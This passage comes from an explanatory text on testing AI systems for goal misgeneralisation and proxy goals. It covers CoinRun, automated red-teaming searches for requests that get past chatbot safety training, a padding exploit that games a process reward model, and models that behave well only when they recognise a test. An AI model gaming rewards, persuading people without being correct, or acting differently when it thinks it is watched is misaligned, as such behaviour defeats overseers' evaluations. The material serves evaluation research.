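In the seven cases, testers knew what the system was supposed to do and searched for situations in which it did it badly. With more general AI systems, testers also want to know which goal the system has learned. It may have learned a proxy goal, which leads to the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but can lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the system still acts skilfully in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

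### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The best known uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. Everything else varied, so the agent couldn't memorise a route. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still made its way competently to the right end and generally ignored the coin.

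This agent kept its skills but used them to reach the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues consider this potentially more dangerous than a failure of skill, such as falling into a pit, because a capable agent can do more damage than a clumsy one.

An agent can reach a goal by accident, so its success rate may not show whether it was pursuing that goal. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a similar agent that got the coin in 59.1% of test levels, but a baseline that ignored the coin got it in 55.5%, because it often ran into the coin by accident. The trained agent's small advantage may come only from dying or getting stuck less often.

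Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels largely fixed the fault. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level also handled coins placed elsewhere in the level. Both fixes are easy for a developer who already suspects that the coin's position matters.

### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

Training alone can't always determine which goal an agent learns. Two goals may call for the same behaviour in every training situation but very different behaviour in some new one. A lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states that training may then produce a capable agent that pursues the wrong goal, since the training results are consistent with both.

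In such a case, the goal an agent learns depends on what its network picks up most easily and on what the agent learned before. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object, such as a red cross, in a maze. Most then had a second round of training with a different object. In the tests, each agent chose between two objects. There were 276 possible pairs, most of them unlike anything in the agent's training.

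The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating. The scores correctly predicted which object an agent chose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Preferences from the first round of training often persisted after the second, even for features that the second object didn't have.

Brown and Young also predicted the preferences from the training history alone. In the simplest version of their model, training on one object raises the value of others in proportion to their similarity:

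value of another object = value of the training object × similarity(other, training) / similarity(training, training)

Suppose a shared shape adds 3 to the similarity and a shared colour adds 1, and that training gives a red cross a value of 4. A black cross then gets 4 × 3/4 = 3 and a red ring gets 4 × 1/4 = 1. The odds of choosing the cross over the ring are e raised to the difference in their values, so the agent is e² ≈ 7 times as likely to go to the black cross as to the red ring.

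The full model, fitted only to agents with one round of training, also predicted the preferences of agents with two rounds. All the agents had the same kind of network and were in small mazes, so their preferences may not carry over to other systems. For example, shape mattered more than colour for these agents, but an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

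### The coin on a ten-by-ten map

CoinRun also shows that whether a search can reveal a proxy goal depends on the choice of scenario parameters and measures. In a simplified example, the agent always reaches the right end of the level alive and gets the coin only if the coin is there. The objective is 1 if the level ends without the agent getting the coin and 0 otherwise. The archive divides each of two measures into ten intervals.

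| Coin in the generated levels | Measures | Cells filled | Cells with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always at the end | coin position, number of enemies | 10 | 0 |
| Anywhere | coin position, number of enemies | 100 | 90 |
| Anywhere | number of gaps, number of enemies | 100 | 100 |

If the generator always puts the coin at the end, the search can fill only the last column of the map, however many simulations it runs, and the agent succeeds in every cell of that column. If the generator can move the coin and the coin's position is a measure, the other nine columns fill with failures, and the pattern is easy to see on the map.

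In the last row, the search finds a failure in every cell of the map, but the map doesn't show the cause. Each cell contains a level with the coin away from the end, so the agent seems to fail regardless of gaps and enemies, and a tester might conclude that it is a poor player. The tester can find the cause by saving every simulated level, including the successes that the search discards, and plotting the result against each scenario parameter. The plots would show that the agent succeeds only when the coin is at the end.

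With a real agent, 90 is an upper limit, because the agent sometimes gets the coin by accident. If this happens in 55.5% of levels, the chance of it happening in all of ten independent levels is 0.555¹⁰, or about 0.3%. A search that tries ten levels in a cell will therefore nearly always find a failure there, unless every route in that part of the map leads through the coin. In random testing, the same agent would succeed in more than half of the levels.

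### What carries over from the engineering cases

The tester in this example doesn't have to suspect the coin if the search varies whatever the level generator can vary. The joystick study found the two bottles in a line this way.

Testers can still check that a generated case is solvable. For CoinRun, they could use an agent trained with some randomly placed coins as the reference policy.

Replaying a failure with one thing changed is as useful for a learned goal as for a robot arm's cost function. Occasionally a tester can also read the policy directly, as in a case study in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), where the policy was a small decision tree. The agent had to avoid lava and reach a goal that was always in the top right corner during training. The tree showed that the agent hadn't learned the general task, and tests with the goal and the lava in other places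 confirmed this. But the agent got stuck in those tests, so it is less clear than in CoinRun that it was skilfully pursuing some other goal.

An agent's failures alone do not show which goal it is pursuing. The CoinRun agent could have been trying to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level, since both goals lead past the coin to the same place. Langosco and colleagues distinguished the two by making the wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. Generating more failures would not have settled this if every level had a solid wall. A tester has to think of goals that would explain the failures and then build situations in which those goals lead to different behaviour.

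### What doesn't carry over

The joystick study could simulate 10,000 scenarios in about 20 minutes. Testing whether an AI agent would misuse access to a company's accounts may require days of simulated work, with believable colleagues, documents and bank transfers. A search limited to a few hundred such tests will leave most of a map empty.

The robot scenarios were short lists of numbers, such as the coordinates of two bottles, so adding a centimetre to one coordinate gives a slightly different scene. Written requests are harder to vary in small steps, so searches usually need a language model to rewrite the text and often to assign it to a cell in the archive, as in Q-DIG, and the model can assign it to the wrong cell.

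Success is also harder to recognise. A robot arm has either reached the bottle or not, but people disagree about whether an answer is harmful. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) reports a check of 100 answers in which two people agreed 83% of the time and GPT-4 agreed with people 81% of the time. Feedback can also reward the appearance of success. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often.

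### Searches for harmful answers

The archive in *Rainbow Teaming*, the chatbot search from which Q-DIG took its idea, has 100 cells, one for each combination of ten risk categories and ten request styles. The search picks a stored request and a target cell, and a language model rewrites the request to fit that cell. Another model compares the chatbot's answer to the new request with its answer to the cell's current elite, and the request that drew the less safe answer stays in the cell. Samvelyan and colleagues used comparisons because a numerical score has a maximum, and once a request reaches it, no later request can score higher, even if it draws a less safe answer.

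After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the requests in the archive worked against small versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. Training a chatbot on such requests made it more resistant, even when a new search was run against it. According to Samvelyan's thesis, developers used the method to test and improve Llama 3. But the risk categories and styles are fixed in advance, so the archive can't gain a new category of harm.

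In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) instead used continuous measures of how indirect a request is and how much authority the user claims. The archive has 625 cells, and the objective is a harm score from 0 to 1.

| Model | Cells filled | Cells with a score above 0.5 | Average score | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 370 | 0.93 | 366.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 | 0.73 | 165.8 |
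| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 | 0.47 | 213.2 |

GPT-5-Mini has a higher QD-score than GPT-OSS-20B only because the search filled twice as many cells for it. None of GPT-5-Mini's answers scored above 0.5.

Munshi and colleagues interpret groups of neighbouring failing cells as regions where many different requests lead to similar failures. The map only partly supports this, because other requests in the same cells may be harmless.

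Other searches divide the requests differently. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) labels each cell with a general strategy and how the request is encoded, so that developers can sort what they find. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) groups requests with similar text instead of using a grid.

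All these measures describe the request, so the resulting maps can show which requests get past a chatbot's safety training, but they are poor evidence of what goal the chatbot is pursuing. To look for a proxy goal, a tester would need measures, like the position of the coin, that affect whether the intended goal and a possible proxy lead to different behavior. For a chatbot that may have learned to please users instead of informing them, one such measure could be how far the correct answer is from what the user wants to hear.

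#### Searching for flaws in a reward

*Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) applied MAP-Elites to a model that scores the steps of a mathematical solution. Developers use such scores to train other models, and models trained on flawed scores can learn the wrong goal. The search edited correct solutions to make the final answer wrong and looked for edits that raised the score. Its measures were the type and size of the edit.

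The main weakness it found was padding. Suppose a wrong solution has four steps with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, an average of 0.7. Adding four empty "checking" steps that each score 0.9 raises the average to 0.8 but leaves the lowest score at 0.1. In the experiment, padding produced 44 successful edits when the total was the average of the step scores, but only one when it was the lowest step score. After further training on the successful edits, the 44 fell to one when the experiment was repeated.

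Shihab and Afrin also examined whether such repairs limit how severe the remaining failures can be. They built an artificial map of 576 cells with known severities and repaired each cell that the search had visited. With 96% of the cells repaired, the worst remaining failure was still 62% as severe as the worst original one. They proved that coverage alone cannot limit the worst case, because the most severe failure may be in the one cell that the search missed. Setting a limit would require knowing how far any possible failure is from a tested one, and how quickly severity can change over that distance. Nobody has a good way to measure either for requests in ordinary language.

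### One correct answer or sixteen

A tester who tries one version of a situation once can easily miss a failure. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, their average score fell to 85.8%.

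If all sixteen answers were independent, a model with 97% single-try accuracy would get all of them right only 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61% of the time. The actual figure is higher because many errors are the same error repeated on the same question. But failing one question only weakly predicts failing its variants. For example, Gemini 4 Carbon answered 93.8% of questions correctly on all four tries. If the four questions in a family were unrelated, it would get every answer right in 0.938⁴ ≈ 77.4% of families, and the actual figure was 80.5%.

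Most of these failures are therefore tied to one particular picture or wording, whereas the CoinRun agent's failures follow a rule that holds across levels with different gaps and enemies. Once a search has found a failure, a tester can generate close variants of it to help tell which kind it is. If the failure disappears in most of them, it is probably a local error, such as misreading a picture. If it persists and changes predictably with one feature, a proxy goal becomes a more plausible explanation.

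About 8% of the wrong answers resemble the CoinRun failure. In these, the model either gave the solution to the well-known version of a puzzle that had a key detail changed, or accepted a false premise. Most of the others were errors of visual perception, which have little to do with goals. Kelly and colleagues built the questions from ones that some model had already got wrong, so the rates don't show how often models fail at easy questions in general.

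### Training on the levels with the most regret

Regret can also help prevent goal misgeneralisation during training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies mazes in which a mouse has to find cheese that is usually in the top left corner. It calls a level "distinguishing" if going to the corner and going to the cheese lead to different behaviour.

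Standard training maximises the average reward over all training levels. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and 1% of the levels are distinguishing, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can therefore end with this mouse. Minimax regret training instead aims to

minimise, over all policies, the largest regret in any level.

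A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret in every distinguishing level, however rare those levels are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy within ε of the optimum for this objective is also within ε of the best possible average reward under any later mix of the same levels. The basic proof assumes that the agent can see the whole level.

In practice, a program keeps a store of levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them. The most advanced version tested, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels and keeps the edited levels with the highest estimated regret. ACCEL resembles MAP-Elites, but without measures or cells.

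With standard training, about 10% of the levels had to be distinguishing levels for the mouse to learn to go to the cheese, while all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%. In a second maze, where the proxy was a dish that usually had the cheese on it, standard training also succeeded with 1%. In a third, the agent had to collect keys to open chests and could wrongly learn to collect keys for their own sake. When ACCEL could use the exact highest possible reward for each level, it prevented goal misgeneralisation in all three mazes, even with 0.001% distinguishing levels.

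An exact best reward is rarely available outside such mazes. Without it, the program used the highest reward the agent had ever achieved in the level. In the maze with keys and chests, this made ACCEL do worse than standard training. Levels with few chests rarely gave a high reward by chance, so the program underestimated the best possible reward in them and chose other levels. The football study's estimate of regret has the same weakness when no reference policy plays a position well.

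The method also depends on what the generator can produce. If the cheese was in the corner in every training level and the edits couldn't move it, selecting levels by regret never exposed the proxy goal. With edits that could move the cheese, ACCEL prevented the failure even when none of the original levels distinguished the proxy from the intended goal. The method also needs the reward to be correct in unusual levels, which is a strong assumption for an AI system whose developers find it hard to say what they want in unusual cases.

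To examine the results, Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the walls and the mouse's starting place fixed and moved the cheese to 122 squares. The better methods produced mice that reached the cheese on more of these squares. This test works like an archive with the cheese's coordinates as measures, but the researchers could choose those measures only because they already knew the proxy.

### What nobody thought to vary

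A sceptic can object that testers always face this difficulty, because they can't vary something that nobody thought to represent. The developer puts every coin at the end of the level because the coin's position seems unimportant, and may leave position out of the test generator for the same reason. Testing would then be least likely to find the proxy goals that matter most.

Learned measures partly address this objection. Q-DEG uses activations, and AURORA, an earlier method described in *Vector Quantized-Elites*, uses a neural network to find differences between behaviours. With either method, nobody has to name the coin's position as a measure. But if the generator puts every coin at the end, no measure will separate levels by coin position.

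Open-ended generators address this other half of the problem because they don't have a fixed list of parameters. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, had one language model invent tasks for another, write the code for them and score the answers. The first model kept a task only if it judged the task interestingly different from similar ones in the archive. In 5,000 rounds, GPT-4o invented 1,330 tasks for itself, from logic puzzles to the interpretation of legal texts. People judged 92.2% of the tasks they checked to be clear and valid. GPT-4o solved a riddle with 17 clues but failed to carry out three simple arithmetic operations in a row.

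About a fifth of the proposed tasks were still new at the end, so the search was not exhausted. The sceptic's limit is looser here but still applies, because the generator can propose tasks the testers did not think of, but only those the model can produce. The same model also attempted the tasks and judged which were interesting, so if it has a blind spot, it may not propose the task that would reveal it. Using models from different developers as generators would help if their blind spots differ. Records of real use could supply situations that no model proposed, as crash reports did for traffic scenarios.

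### Models that recognise a test

Testing also relies on a system behaving the same way in the test as in use. The joystick arm's program could not behave differently, because the same inputs always produced the same motion. A general AI system might notice signs of a test, such as an invented company name or a suspiciously easy chance to steal money. If it behaves better when it notices them, a map may show no failures only because the scenarios were unconvincing.

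Suppose a model recognises 90% of generated scenarios as tests and behaves well in all of them, but misbehaves in 20% of the rest. In 1,000 random scenarios, it would misbehave in 20 of the 100 it didn't recognise as tests, or 2% of the total. In real use, where it correctly recognises that nobody is testing it, the rate could be 20%.

Here, failures occur only in scenarios that the model doesn't recognise as tests, so a search guided by failures keeps those scenarios and generates more like them. It would gradually move towards convincing scenarios without anyone having to specify what makes a scenario convincing. This works only if the generator can already produce some convincing scenarios. Searching for extreme scores can also make scenarios less convincing, since extreme situations tend to look staged.

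Testers could add a measure of whether the tested model recognises a scenario as a test. A second model could estimate how much each scenario looks like a test, or a classifier could estimate from the tested model's activations whether it has recognised one. If failures clustered in the part of the map with the least convincing scenarios, the model might be treating those scenarios as fiction, and the failures might not occur in real use. If failures occurred only in convincing scenarios, good results in obvious tests would be little evidence of good behaviour in real use. Either estimate could be wrong, so testers would also need to compare the estimates with the model's behaviour in recorded real tasks.

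Training a model on the failures that a scenario generator finds could make the problem worse. The model might learn the intended goal, or it might learn to recognise that generator's scenarios and behave well only in them. A new search with the same generator would find fewer failures in either case. To tell the two apart, testers would need scenarios from a different source that they had kept out of training.
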